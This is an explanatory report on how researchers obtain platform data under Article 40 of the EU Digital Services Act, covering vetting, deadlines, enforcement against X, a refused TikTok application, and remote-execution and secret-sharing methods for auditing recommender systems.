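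A researcher who wants public data applies directly to the company. She must be independent of commercial interests, disclose her funding, keep the data secure, and show that she needs it to study systemic risks. She doesn't need a post at a research organisation. The company must then provide access "without undue delay", and in real time where technically possible. TikTok's and Meta's research interfaces are examples of this route. If a company turns her down, no regulator can make the request for her. She can complain to a regulator or the Commission, but the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025) explain that the Commission gives no opinion on individual cases. It acts only if it suspects a systemic infringement.

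Systemic risks, the DSA's term for society-wide harms, include the spread of illegal content and negative effects on elections, fundamental rights, public health, minors and mental well-being. Researchers can easily qualify with a project on teenagers' feeds but would struggle to qualify with a study of why certain songs become popular. Vetted researchers may also test whether a platform's measures against these risks work. Article 40(12), which covers access to public data, does not mention this purpose.

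### Finding out what to ask for

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), which came into force on 29 October 2025, sets out the procedure for non-public data. Wagner saw a problem in the Meta partnership, where the academics depended on the company's staff to learn which data existed. The regulation addresses this by requiring each platform to publish a data catalogue that describes the data researchers may request and how the company organises them. The platform must update the catalogue regularly, especially to reflect its own risk assessments. TikTok had identified some of the problems with its feed in its assessments, according to the Commission, so its catalogue ought to include data related to them.

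The company still writes the catalogue, and nobody requires it to be exhaustive. But a researcher may ask for data that it leaves out. The European Commission gives examples of what she can request:

- profile information and networks of relationships between users
- records of what individuals saw and how they responded
- the data that a platform uses to personalise recommendations
- advertising prices and targeting data
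- the results of A/B tests and other tests of new features
- archives of moderated content, and logs of changes to the moderation system.

This covers most of the evidence that Meta's academic partners could obtain only by invitation. The examples do not include code, model weights or internal documents about what executives knew. A researcher could request these, since the examples do not limit what she can ask for, but she would have to persuade the regulator that they count as data and that her project needs them.

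### Getting vetted

The researcher applies through an online portal that the Commission runs. Article 40(8) sets seven conditions, and she must show that she:

1. is affiliated to a research organisation
2. is independent of commercial interests
3. has disclosed who funds the research
4. can keep the data secure and confidential
5. needs these data, for this period, and asks for no more than is proportionate
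6. will use them to study systemic risks or the measures against them
7. will publish her results free of charge within a reasonable period.

The term "research organisation" comes from EU copyright law. *DSA Recital 97* confirms that, for the DSA, it can include civil society groups that do scientific research mainly to support a public-interest mission. Independent researchers and journalists who are not affiliated with a research organisation can use only the public-data route. Vetted access is not limited to people in the EU. The Delegated Regulation provides for transfers of personal data to other countries, though such transfers may take longer to approve.

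The Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, warns in *Article 40 DSA* that disclosing commercial interests is not enough to meet the second condition. The Delegated Regulation asks for a declaration about interests "relevant to the specific project", which leaves room to dispute whether, for example, an old grant from a rival platform counts. The regulator also expects applicants to state the source, amount and duration of each funding contribution, including grants still under consideration.

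The design of the study matters most for the fifth condition. Researchers must first consider whether public data would be enough, according to Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access*. If the data are available elsewhere, the applicant has to justify requesting them, and their poor quality is a valid reason. Applicants could therefore support their case with evidence such as AI Forensics' finding that TikTok's interface failed to return one in eight videos.

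A team that wants to compare TikTok, Instagram and YouTube needs a separate application for each. A doctoral student who joins the project later needs her own application before she may see the data.

Researchers can apply to the regulator in their own country or directly to the one in the country where the platform has its EU base. The home regulator makes an initial assessment and forwards the application to the regulator at the platform's base, which makes the final decision. Many applications therefore go to the Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán. Because it expects a high volume, it encourages researchers in the EU to apply through their own country's regulator, which spreads the initial assessments across national regulators.

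### From request to access

If the regulator approves an application, it sends the company a "reasoned request", a formal demand for the data on the researcher's behalf. The request specifies when access must begin and end and how the company must provide it. The regulator also publishes an overview of the request, so other researchers can see what has been obtained and ask for something similar. If the regulator rejects an application, it must tell the researcher why.

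The company can ask the regulator to amend the request only on the grounds that it does not have access to the data, or that providing them would create significant vulnerabilities in the security of its service or the protection of confidential information, particularly trade secrets. In either case, it must propose an alternative that would be sufficient for the research.

Users' privacy is not a separate ground for a company to object. The DSA mentions personal data and confidential information separately in the same article, so a company with a privacy concern probably has to present it as a security objection. Regulators deal with privacy mainly when they vet the researcher and choose the means of access.

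A company that claims data are unavailable must support the claim with evidence. The data may not exist, for example, or encryption may prevent the company from accessing them. The regulator must consider whether the obstacle is permanent. If the company raises concerns about trade secrets or security, the regulator weighs how likely and severe the harm would be and how far the chosen means of access would already prevent it. Commercial considerations can justify stricter conditions, but the European Commission says they do not automatically justify a refusal.

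If the company disagrees with the regulator's answer, it can ask for mediation at its own expense. The regulator may decline to take part. It may also invite the researcher, who otherwise could not take part. Mediation cannot force the regulator to change its decision, and if the two sides fail to agree, that decision stands. Either side can go to court at any time.

| Step | Deadline |
|---|---|
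| The regulator decides on the application | 80 working days after submission |
| The company asks for an amendment | 15 days after it receives the request |
| The regulator decides on the amendment | 15 days |
| The company asks for mediation | 5 working days after that decision |
| The parties agree on a mediator and begin | 20 working days after the company asks |
| Mediation ends | At most 40 working days after it begins |
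| The company reports that it has given access | 3 working days after doing so |

An undisputed application should therefore take about 16 weeks, plus the time that the regulator allows for delivery. If the company uses every step, the total rises to about 33 weeks, or nearly eight months, not counting public holidays. The regulator can also extend the first step by any length of time if it gives reasons and a new date. Doctoral students with three years of funding may therefore want to apply in their first year.

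Access ends on the date in the request, and a researcher who wants more time must apply again. The regulator can also end access early if an investigation shows that she no longer meets the conditions. Information from a third party, which could presumably be the platform, may prompt the investigation. The regulator must let the researcher respond before ending her access.

### Choosing the means of access

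The regulator, rather than the company, chooses how the researcher gets the data. It can have the company send files to her university, or let her collect the data through an interface and store them there. For more sensitive data, it can require a "secure processing environment", in effect a clean room, which the platform or a third party may run.

Platforms publish the means of access they prefer for each kind of data in their catalogue, and the researcher proposes her own in her application. Neither proposal binds the regulator. It has to consider, among other things, the risks to the people in the data, the university's encryption and access controls, plans for backups, storage and deletion, any training the researchers have had, and any confidentiality agreements. A university can support its case with a letter committing it to provide the necessary safeguards.

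The operator of a clean room must document that it has rules to minimise unauthorised reading, copying or removal of data, gives each researcher a personal login that opens only the data in her request, and keeps access logs long enough to audit them. It must also document that it provides enough computing power for the project and monitors whether all these measures work. The computing requirement is sensible because without it, a clean room too slow to run the analysis would comply.

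The company must also supply codebooks, changelogs and other documents that explain the data. Meta does not explain the fields in its research interface, so this documentation alone would help. A company may not restrict standard analytical tools or impose deletion rules that hinder the research unless the request allows it. In a vetted project, Meta would need the regulator's approval for a routine like its monthly deletion of saved results.

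These rules are much better at preventing researchers from misusing the data than at ensuring the data is reliable. The company extracts the records itself, and clean room documentation does not have to include an independent check that the records are complete.

### Data protection

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies throughout. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the national data protection authorities. The final version of its *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), dated 17 September, has no section on Article 40, which covers vetted access. When respondents to the consultation pointed out the gap, the EDPB (2026) answered that it would address the article separately. For now, researchers have to rely mainly on the Delegated Regulation to work out how the GDPR fits with vetted access.

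Under the GDPR, anyone who uses personal data needs a legal basis, and sensitive data, such as information about health, need a further justification. The company can rely on its legal obligation to provide the requested data, and on substantial public interest for any sensitive data. The researcher needs her own legal basis, which can be a task in the public interest or legitimate interests. For sensitive data, she can also rely on either substantial public interest or scientific research. Neither has to rely on users' consent, which would be impossible to collect from a representative sample of millions.

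It is less clear who is responsible for the data after the company provides them. The GDPR gives the main duties to the "controller", the person or organisation that decides why and how to use the data. The Delegated Regulation assigns this role only for personal details in the application portal, where each regulator is a separate controller. The nearest guidance on shared platform data concerns another law, the Digital Markets Act, under which Google's parent company must share search data with competitors. In a letter to the Commission, the EDPB's chair, Talus (2026), welcomed the view that the company and the recipients would be separate controllers, each with its own obligations. The same reasoning would make a university responsible for files it receives. But the EDPB called its comments "highly contextual", and it is harder to say who the controller is when a project runs inside a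 platform's own clean room.

The researcher must justify why she needs the data, why she needs them in the requested format, and why they must cover the requested period. She must also show that she has assessed the risks to the people concerned, for example with a data protection impact assessment, the GDPR's formal procedure for this. The regulator may consult a data protection authority, which keeps its own power to judge whether the project complies. Vetted status therefore does not guarantee that the privacy authorities will be satisfied.

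The general rules on research are changing too. The EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* (2026) are still a consultation draft, and Inside Privacy's *New EDPB Guidelines on the Use of Personal Data in Scientific Research* (2026) notes that they do not cover other EU laws on research. The Commission's proposed Digital Omnibus would define "scientific research" in the GDPR for the first time (Wyber, *What Counts as Scientific Research?*, 2026). In late November 2026, EU lawmakers had yet to negotiate the final wording. In its *Position Statement Digital Omnibus*, Science Europe urges them to define research by its methods rather than its expected contribution to innovation, and to include work that checks earlier results. A narrow definition could make it harder for overseers to use the research justification for sensitive data.

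### A worked application

Suppose a team at a French university wants to know how many teenagers in France get a feed full of sad or suicidal videos, which Amnesty's test accounts could not show, and whether a change TikTok made to protect minors reduced that number. The team applies through Arcom, the French regulator, which assesses the application and sends it to Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish regulator, because TikTok has its EU base in Dublin.

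The team asks for a random sample of 20,000 French accounts of users aged 13 to 17, with 5,000 accounts of young adults for comparison. The sample should contain about 2,000 teenagers in a rabbit hole if the rate is one in ten, and about two if it is one in ten thousand. At a true rate of 1%, the margin of error would be about 0.14 percentage points. Halving that margin would take four times as many children's records, which would be hard to call proportionate.

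The records cover 12 weeks, six before TikTok's change and six after it. The team requests these fields:

| Data | Purpose | Limit on the request |
|---|---|---|
| A random code for each account | To connect the videos that one user saw | No usernames, contacts or device details |
| Age in years | To compare younger and older teenagers | No date of birth |
| Video identifier and TikTok's content labels | To work out which videos were sad | Only inside the clean room |
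| Day, and order of videos in each session | To see whether the feed narrowed | No time of day |
| Time watched, likes and skips | To see what the feed responded to | No searches, comments or messages |
| Strength of the signals behind each recommendation | To see why the video appeared | Broad bands instead of exact scores |
| Results of any relevant A/B tests, and a log of changes to the feed | To separate the change from other causes | Totals for each test group |

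As with the Netflix ratings, removing names and times would not make these histories anonymous. A history of self-harm videos may also suggest something about a teenager's health. The team therefore treats the data as sensitive, relies on the research justification, and proposes a clean room run by a third party instead of a file transfer. It promises to export only figures based on at least 20 accounts, submits an impact assessment, and asks for 12 months of access. To show that public data would not be enough, it points out that TikTok's research interface contains no exposure data.

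TikTok might object that it does not know its users' ages. The objection is serious because the EDPB advises platforms not to rely on the DSA's child-protection article alone to store the results of age checks permanently. The team can avoid the problem by asking for whatever age TikTok uses to apply its settings for teenagers, and whether the user declared that age or TikTok estimated it.

TikTok might also call the recommendation signals a trade secret and offer weekly averages for each age group. Coimisiún na Meán would have to decide whether the averages were enough for the research. It should reject them because they could hide the teenagers with the most extreme feeds. A better compromise would be to keep the individual histories and broaden the signal bands.

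A team that gets the data cannot show them to peer reviewers or reuse them for another project. A second team that wants to check the findings must apply separately, though it can copy much of the request from the published overview.

The request for A/B test results is the weakest part of the application. If the team only compared the feed before and after the change, it could mistake an effect of the start of the school year for an effect of TikTok's measures, so it needs results from a randomised test. Article 40 gives researchers access to data, but a company can answer that the data do not exist. If TikTok never tested the change on a random group of teenagers, the article does not let the team make it run the test now.

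## What has the European scheme produced so far?

The EU opened its portal for vetted access applications on 28 October 2025. By 19 May 2026, regulators had received 49 applications, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Most asked for data from social media platforms, on risks such as illegal content, advertising transparency and AI features. A Commission official said at the time that no researcher had yet obtained access (Brandstätter, *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*, 2026).

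Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute, told a conference on 16 September 2026 that regulators had not approved any applications, according to notes on her talk by Bruns (*Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*, 2026). This is the most recent count, and regulators may have approved an application since then.

Regulators normally have 80 working days to decide, so even an application that arrived on 19 May was due an answer by about 10 September. Unless applicants withdrew, regulators had therefore refused or delayed all 49 applications. Weller said regulators go through several rounds of questions with researchers before they consider approval.

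### A refused request

Catalina Goanta and Anda Iamnitchi applied on the day the portal opened, and they explain in *If at first you don't succeed* how their application failed. Their team of two computer scientists and a legal scholar, from two Dutch universities, wanted to study how money drove political content on TikTok during Romania's 2024 presidential election. Hidden payments to influencers and political live streams seemed to have given some candidates an unfair boost. The Commission's own investigation of TikTok over election risks, opened in December 2024, strengthened the case for treating this as a systemic risk.

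Some of the data they wanted were public, such as posts from particular accounts, but faults in TikTok's research interface made them hard to get. They also asked for non-public data: records of videos that people had reshared outside TikTok, content that users had reported, and TikTok's internal guidelines for enforcing its rules.

They applied through the Dutch regulator. On 19 February 2026 the Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, refused the request because it failed five of the seven conditions:

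- The team had not proved its affiliation, because it had sent documents in a language that the Irish regulator does not accept.
- It had written too little about its independence from commercial interests.
- It had not shown that it could keep the data secure and confidential.
- It had not justified the data and the periods it asked for.
- It had not explained well enough what it would publish and how that fitted with data protection.

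By elimination, the team met the conditions on disclosing its funding and studying a systemic risk. Platforms often refuse requests for public data because they dispute the systemic risk, but the regulator apparently accepted the one in this team's application.

The language error was an oversight by people with full-time university jobs. The other failures had more to do with the standard of proof. The team had written its security and data plans to the standard that had won its members research grants, but learned that a regulator needs more because a company can challenge the regulator's decision in court. Goanta and Iamnitchi now describe an application as "a legal administrative procedure". They had expected Dutch law to govern theirs, but the decision fell under Irish law.

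Goanta and Iamnitchi advise researchers to involve their university's lawyers, data protection officer and security staff from the start. If two universities apply together, they also need contracts that settle their security standards and who is liable for a leak. Goanta and Iamnitchi think they applied too early, before the regulators had published much guidance, and they warn that weak applications take up space in a long queue. Yet they do not ask for lower standards, because they think the public would be right to object if researchers could get such sensitive data without strict safeguards.

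This is one case, reported by the applicants themselves, but they had little to gain by reporting it. Two of them had taken part in a European Research Council pilot that worked through the procedure with regulators and platforms. If even they misjudged what the regulator wanted, most other applicants probably will too.

### Requests for public data

Researchers have had more success with public data, for which they apply directly to the companies. TikTok and YouTube disclose their acceptance rates under the EU's code of conduct on disinformation. *Open Sesame?* (Klinger, Ohme and Seiling, 2026) presents these rates alongside the waiting times that researchers report to the DSA40 Data Access Tracker, an online form run by two German research institutes. X's acceptance rate comes from the Commission's decision against the company, which is described in *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access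 Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026).

| Platform | Applications accepted | Average wait reported to the tracker |
|---|---|---|
| X | 4.7% in May 2024 | 69 days (17 cases) |
| TikTok | 34% in the second half of 2024, 76% in the first half of 2025 | 32 days (13 cases) |
| YouTube | 33% in the second half of 2024, 61% in the first half of 2025 | 13 days (3 cases) |

In a March 2026 talk that Bruns also recorded, two members of the tracker's team said that X rejects about three quarters of applications, while TikTok approves about three quarters. The TikTok figure is so close to the company's own that it may be the same one.

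The DSA40 Data Access Collaboratory's *DSA40 Data Access Tracker* relies on researchers to volunteer reports of their requests, whether granted, rejected or pending, and those with a grievance have more reason to report. If rejected researchers were three times as likely to report as successful ones, a true rejection rate of 50% would look like 75%. The bias could also run the other way, because researchers who give up on an application have no decision to report. Meta's application form has 55 questions, compared with 8 for Snap's, according to *Data Access for Researchers under the Digital Services Act*.

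The companies' figures should not have this bias, but they omit the common reasons for rejection. TikTok's approval rate more than doubled within a year, and nobody outside the company can tell whether TikTok became more generous or applicants learned what to write in their applications.

The tracker's reports give some reasons. Platforms often define research on systemic risks very narrowly. Some researchers described a long exchange in which the company repeatedly made them narrow their purpose and the data they requested. Others said that a company had rejected them for living outside the EU, which is not a valid ground.

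### The fine against X

In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, including €40 million for failing to give researchers proper access to public data. Its reasoning became public in January 2026, when Republicans on a US House committee released a redacted copy of the decision, presenting it as evidence of European censorship.

For five months after the obligation took effect, X had no defined process for assessing applications and granted none. It later said that three employees worked on applications part-time. X would ask applicants for more information on one point and then reject them on another. It sometimes took more than a month to reply, but demanded answers from applicants within two weeks.

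X defended its refusals with a strict reading of the law. Marsh and Seiling illustrate this reading with an American researcher who wants to collect posts about influence campaigns in several countries' elections, including some in the EU. X would have refused her for living outside the EU, for studying how people use X rather than how its systems work, and for not limiting her data to the EU. The Commission rejected all three arguments. The law limits the purpose of the research, and a comparison with elections elsewhere can help explain a risk in Europe.

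The Commission also decided that X may not charge researchers for public data or require them to belong to an institution to get it. Anyone could buy equivalent data from X for $5,000 a month, so it is hard to argue that the data were too sensitive for academics.

The ruling on scraping may be the most important part of the Commission's decision against X. X's terms of service barred researchers from collecting public data independently, and the Commission found that this directly contradicts the DSA. Researchers who meet the conditions for public data don't need permission before scraping. X could still block their programs, and they would then have to show that they qualify. The decision binds only X, but the same article applies to every very large platform, so the ruling should help teams that check a company's research interface against its website.

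X won on one point, the duration of the access it granted. The Commission ordered X to submit, by mid-April 2026, an action plan for providing free access, a faster procedure and a way to request larger quotas.

### The other cases

In October 2025 the Commission announced preliminary findings that Meta and TikTok had also made it too burdensome for researchers to get public data. Meta denied any breach, while TikTok argued that the DSA's demands conflict with EU privacy law. Campaigners continued to complain about both companies, and Democracy Reporting International (2025) called the access they gave researchers the most restrictive of the platforms it had analysed. When the Commission listed its enforcement on data access in May 2026, the decision against X was still the only one that found a company in breach.

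The same list includes commitments that the Commission accepted from AliExpress, a Chinese online marketplace. The Commission has also fined AliExpress €550 million, but for the sale of illegal, unsafe or counterfeit products (Scott and Jahangir, 2026, *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*).

Enforcement has been slow compared with the length of a research project. The Commission published its preliminary findings against X in July 2024 and reached a decision 17 months later. Marsh and Seiling say it is still unclear how a researcher should challenge an unfounded refusal. All these cases concern public data. The Commission is also responsible for making companies comply with requests for non-public data, but it has nothing to enforce until a regulator approves an application.

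### What counts as "data"

Companies may dispute what they have to hand over. Neither the DSA nor the Delegated Regulation defines "data", and Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, argues that this lets companies choose a definition that suits them. She analysed ten submissions covering 15 of the 25 designated services from the Commission's consultation on the regulation, as well as the catalogues that platforms began to publish in November 2025.

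Booking.com and Amazon argued that "data" should mean only raw, quantitative datasets, while X objected to giving access to raw data. Meta insisted that a company should not have to create new data, for example by building a tool to log something it does not already record.

Meta's argument is reasonable up to a point, but almost every request involves some new work. To supply a random sample of teenagers' viewing histories, a company has to write a query, join several tables and save the result in a new file. If this counted as creating data, a company could refuse nearly every request. Regulators will have to decide how much of this work a company can do before it is creating data rather than retrieving them.

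Booking.com and Amazon's definition would exclude much of the evidence about why a platform behaves as it does. Goanta and Iamnitchi asked for TikTok's internal enforcement guidelines, which would not count because they are text. Annabell is mainly concerned about the humanities and qualitative social science, where researchers often work with documents instead of measurements.

### The catalogues

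The catalogues mostly follow the companies' preferences. According to Annabell, Meta and Google link to datasets and interfaces that already existed. TikTok, Amazon and Temu provide tables mainly of metrics. Zalando, a German fashion retailer, offers the widest range, including A/B tests and documents on content moderation. Shein, another fashion retailer, describes its data so vaguely that researchers may be able to ask for more than it intended to share.

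Klinger and colleagues find meaningful information in only a few catalogues. They cite the pornography site XNXX's catalogue as a good example, though still incomplete, and Meta's as a bad one. In September 2026 Weller still considered the catalogues "highly superficial". A retailer and a pornography site, rather than the companies with the most influence on politics and teenagers, have shown that a more useful catalogue is possible.

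### New procedure or excessive demands?

*Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025) warned that the first requests would be slow, because researchers focus on method and independence while regulators and university data protection officers worry about legal liability. In December 2025, after the first applications had arrived, the Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, was still recruiting a manager for the work (*Assistant Director, Vetted Researchers*, 2025). MLex's *Irish regulator clarifies application process for DSA researcher data access* (2026) reported the regulator's guidance for applicants on 20 February, one day after Goanta and Iamnitchi received their refusal.

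Problems of this kind should fade, and the rise in TikTok's and YouTube's acceptance rates suggests that a new access scheme can improve quickly. But these problems do not explain the whole record. A team that applied as soon as the Irish guidance appeared was due a decision by mid-June. Three months later, no application had been approved, so the companies could not have been blocking approved requests. The number of applications was not overwhelming either, as regulators received 49 in 29 weeks, or fewer than two a week across the whole EU.

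The other explanation is that the scheme requires too much of applicants. *Puppets or partners?* (2026) warns that they may not know enough about a company's data to specify what they need. Klinger and colleagues point out that applicants must document their funding before they can request data, while funders usually want to know that a project will get its data before they pay for it. Weller adds that universities have to meet international standards for information security.

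Goanta and Iamnitchi's refusal supports both explanations, the novelty of the procedure and a fault in its design. Better guidance would have prevented the language error, and probably the thin statements on commercial interests and publication. The failures on security and necessity are harder to blame on inexperience, because a team can read all the guidance and still lack a secure computing system or a description of TikTok's logs. On this evidence, novelty explains the lack of approvals in spring 2026 much better than it explains the lack in September. The case for a design fault would be stronger if more refusals were public, since one refusal cannot show which conditions applicants usually fail to meet.

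Poor compliance also explains part of what looks like a design fault. A good catalogue would make the necessity condition much easier to meet. The tracker's team proposes a standard format for all catalogues. *Puppets or partners?* recommends that regulators define a minimum set of data that every platform must make available, including data that can reveal coordinated networks of accounts. Neither change would weaken user protections.

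The first approval may lead straight to a legal dispute. A law firm's note published by Mondaq says that a company that thinks a researcher isn't entitled to any data may need to challenge the Irish regulator's request under Irish broadcasting law, within a tight time limit.

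## Can researchers analyse data that never leaves the platform?

Goanta and Iamnitchi's application failed partly because they had not shown that they could keep TikTok's data secure. Remote execution avoids much of that problem, because the researcher sends her code to the company and never receives the data. The second stage of TikTok's clean room for civil society groups works roughly this way, but only with public data. Two companies have let outsiders try the method on exposure data, and health researchers in England use it routinely.

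### How remote execution works

OpenMined, the nonprofit that builds tools for structured transparency, makes a free program for remote execution called PySyft. An overseer who wanted to know how many sad videos a feed recommends to 13-year-olds could use it like this:

1. The company sets up a PySyft server in its own cloud account and loads the real log. It also publishes mock data, a small table with the same columns but invented contents. One row might describe a 13-year-old who saw 40 videos, six of them sad, although no such user exists.
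2. The researcher writes her analysis in Python and tests it on the mock data.
3. When the code runs without errors, she submits it and explains what it is for.
4. The company's staff read the code when they have time. They can approve or refuse it.
5. The server runs the approved code on the real log.
6. The researcher receives the result after staff have checked it, or after software has added noise to hide any one person's contribution.

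*Private Map-Secure Reduce* (Wagh, Stibler and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a company could also use old records or a few real ones as mock data, which would be more realistic but less private than invented data.

The main advantage over a research interface is that the researcher can write her own analysis. *OpenMined*, a case study on the UK government's website, points out that a company that builds an interface decides in advance which questions it can answer. If an auditor needs something else, the company can say that adding it would cost too much. With PySyft, a researcher can ask a question the company did not foresee, provided the company approves it.

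Federated learning has a narrower purpose than remote execution. It trains one model on data kept by many holders, such as the owners of a million phones. A central server sends each phone a copy of the model. The phone adjusts its copy using its own data and sends back the adjustments, which the server averages before starting another round. Overseers usually want a count, a rate or a comparison instead of a trained model. Remote execution can produce any of these, and it works with a single data holder.

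### The Christchurch Call pilot

In March 2019 a terrorist killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and livestreamed the attack on Facebook. Online content had helped to radicalise him, according to a New Zealand government report. New Zealand and France responded with the Christchurch Call, whose members promised, among other things, to review how algorithms might lead users towards extremist content. In September 2022 New Zealand, the United States, Microsoft and Twitter announced they would support OpenMined in building tools for outside researchers. Microsoft pledged $500,000, according to OpenMined.

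The first phase ended in November 2023. Four researchers, three in the US and one in the UK, had used PySyft to study recommender systems at LinkedIn and at Dailymotion, a French video site.

| | LinkedIn | Dailymotion |
|---|---|---|
| Data | About 70 million feed events | 10 million video recommendations |
| Questions | Does activity differ between industries? Does the choice of recommender system affect who sees job advertisements? | Do three recommender systems treat suggestive videos differently? How evenly do they spread recommendations? |
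| Main safeguard | Noise, with a limit on how much each request could reveal | Staff approval of every query |

OpenDP, the project whose software added the noise, explains that each LinkedIn row recorded the top-ranked post in a user's feed during one session. The researchers compared 18 industry categories with US employment statistics. Technology, finance and law were two to three times as common on LinkedIn as in the workforce, while manual work was under-represented.

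This result mostly shows who uses LinkedIn. Wagh and colleagues present it as proof that the method can uncover subtle algorithmic bias, but a feed without any recommender system could produce the same pattern. The comparison between LinkedIn's AI ranker and its traditional one is more informative. It uses the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 if every item gets the same number of recommendations and close to 1 if a single item gets them all. The AI ranker scored 0.31 and the traditional one 0.28, each give or take 0.02, so the two may not differ on this measure.

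Dailymotion's main recommender system, which handled 77% of traffic, scored 0.68. It gave 75% of its recommendations to the top 10% of videos. If it made 10,000 recommendations from a catalogue of 1,000 videos, the 100 most favoured would average 75 each, and the other 900 would average fewer than three. A second system scored 0.44 and gave 48% of its recommendations to its top 10% of videos.

OpenMined's *New Research Shows Promise for Safe, Secure & Private Auditing* concludes that LinkedIn distributes content more evenly than Dailymotion. The figures point that way, but the LinkedIn data covered only the top post in each session, and people use a professional network differently from a video site. Uneven distribution alone also doesn't show that a recommender system is at fault, since some videos may be much better than others.

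Dailymotion gives each video a "suggestiveness score" based on signs of violence and sexual content. The main system recommended videos with scores across the whole range, while the other two recommended only videos that scored below 0.5. Wagh and colleagues suspect that Dailymotion deliberately separated the videos to protect advertisers' brands or comply with regulations. According to Beers and Toner, the researchers found that the systems did not disproportionately amplify highly suggestive videos. This finding is reassuring only if the company's score is accurate, because a disturbing video with a low score would count as harmless.

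Published accounts of Dailymotion's safeguards conflict. According to OpenMined's case study, PySyft protected all queries with differential privacy. Wagh and colleagues say that Dailymotion chose manual approval instead, yet they also describe its Gini coefficient as differentially private. Readers therefore cannot tell whether the Dailymotion figures contain added noise.

The time and staff effort required are also hard to establish. The first phase lasted about 14 months, but this included building the software. Neither Wagh and colleagues nor Beers and Toner say how many hours the companies' staff spent. Dailymotion's data governance team reviewed every query, and LinkedIn's data managers set a limit for every request. OpenMined also helped the companies, and warned in its case study that PySyft was not yet ready for pilots on private data without OpenMined's help. However, the researchers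 never saw the data, which Beers and Toner say removed the need for extensive legal review.

Most of these accounts come from people with a stake in the method. Wagh and most of his co-authors work at OpenMined, and four of them wrote the pilot's technical report. An outside team could have checked their work by running the same code on the same logs, but only if LinkedIn and Dailymotion had agreed.

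### What the pilot did not test

Neither set of questions was about extremist content, although the Christchurch Call was set up to address it. The researchers also analysed existing logs instead of running experiments, so they could describe what the systems recommended but not how the recommendations affected users. Measuring that would take an A/B test, which the company would have to run before an outsider could analyse the results through PySyft.

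LinkedIn's data would also be poorly suited to studying rabbit holes, because it records only the top post in each session. A researcher could not see how the feed narrowed as the user scrolled.

Both companies volunteered and could refuse any question, so the pilot does not show how the method would work at a company that feared the answer. The researchers also had to trust that the companies had loaded genuine data. They studied the two companies separately, so they did not test a calculation that combined confidential figures from both. By 2025 the participants hoped to expand the project into a global research network, according to the Paris Peace Forum's *A Technical Solution for Algo-Transparency* (2025).

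### Adding up figures that nobody reveals

Extremist videos spread across several services at once, as the Christchurch video did. An overseer may want to know how many accounts reposted such a video on three platforms, while each platform wants to hide its count from its competitors. Secret sharing lets the platforms calculate the total without revealing their separate counts to anyone.

Suppose Platform A counts 120 accounts, Platform B 75 and Platform C 310. They agree to use numbers that wrap around at 1,000, as a clock does at 12, so 1,120 is the same as 120. The limit only has to be larger than any possible total, and Wagh and colleagues use 2^64.

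Each platform splits its count into three shares. A picks 481 and 902 at random and then chooses 737 as the third share, because the three add up to 2,120, which wraps around to 120. It keeps the first share, sends the second to B and sends the third to C. The other two platforms split their counts in the same way:

| | Share for A | Share for B | Share for C | Sum after wrapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
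| A's count | 481 | 902 | 737 | 120 |
| B's count | 256 | 640 | 179 | 75 |
| C's count | 818 | 57 | 435 | 310 |
| Subtotal after wrapping | 555 | 599 | 351 | 505 |

Each platform adds the three shares in its own column and announces the subtotal. The subtotals add up to 1,505, which wraps around to 505, the correct total. B has seen only one of A's shares, 902, and learns nothing from it because A was equally likely to send B any number from 0 to 999.

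Platform A can subtract its own 120 from the total and learn that the other two have 385 between them, but not how many each has. If A and B collude, they can subtract both their counts and find C's 310. Better cryptography would not prevent this, because C's count follows from the total and the other two counts. With ten platforms, nine would have to collude to discover the tenth's count this way.

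The platforms could instead send their shares to three outside organisations, such as a regulator, a university and a charity. This also works when thousands of people or companies contribute, but the organisations must not pool the shares they receive. Simple totals don't take long to compute this way. In one test by Wagh and colleagues, 1,000 nodes, each representing a person, contributed an average sleep score, and three-way secret sharing produced the overall average in about 59 seconds. The system would have returned no result if fewer than 500 nodes had taken part.

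The method also depends on every platform following the procedure and entering accurate numbers. If C entered 31 instead of 310, the total would be 226 and nothing would look wrong. In the simple version above, the last platform to announce its subtotal could choose one that produces any total it wants. Stronger cryptographic protocols can detect participants who break the rules during the calculation, but they cannot detect a false count entered at the start.

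Even if every platform reports honestly, the total may overstate how many people reposted the video, because someone who reposted it on all three platforms is counted three times. To remove the duplicates, the platforms would have to match their users with one another's, which is a much more sensitive calculation than adding three numbers.

### From a pilot to a service

Overseers do not need secret sharing if the data holders are willing to let them see the separate results. *Changes in medication safety indicators in England throughout the covid-19 pandemic* covered 57 million patients without using it. The researchers wrote their code once and sent it to the two companies that hold the patient records of nearly all English family doctors. Each company's system ran the code on its own records. Reviewers checked both sets of summary results for anything that might identify a patient or a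 practice, and the researchers then combined them.

The study used OpenSAFELY, a remote execution service for medical records. A team at Oxford's Bennett Institute runs it with NHS England, the public body that controls the data. The service covers more than 99% of England's population, according to *OpenSAFELY*, a paper on its design. By spring 2026, analysts from 30 organisations had used it on more than 200 projects and published over 100 outputs (OpenSAFELY, 2026).

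SafeInsights applies the same model to education in the United States. Rice University announced that the project has a $90 million grant from the National Science Foundation. SafeInsights plans to let researchers study records from homework systems and digital textbooks. Its partners include Khan Academy and ASSISTments, an online service for mathematics homework.

SafeInsights has detailed procedures but is not yet in routine use. It was still under development when Zhang, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested its approach in *A Case Study Reexamining the Cold-Start Problem in Knowledge Tracing Models*. They wrote a standard analysis of how well different models predict students' answers, designed to return only aggregate figures, and ran it on a public ASSISTments dataset instead of in a SafeInsights enclave. The test showed that researchers can prepare code for such a system, but it did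 not show that the system works.

| | Christchurch Call pilot | SafeInsights | OpenSAFELY |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the data? | The company under study | Learning platforms | Suppliers of GP record systems |
| Who approves a study? | The company | SafeInsights and the learning platform | NHS England |
| Who checks the results? | The company, or software that adds noise | The learning platform | Two trained checkers |
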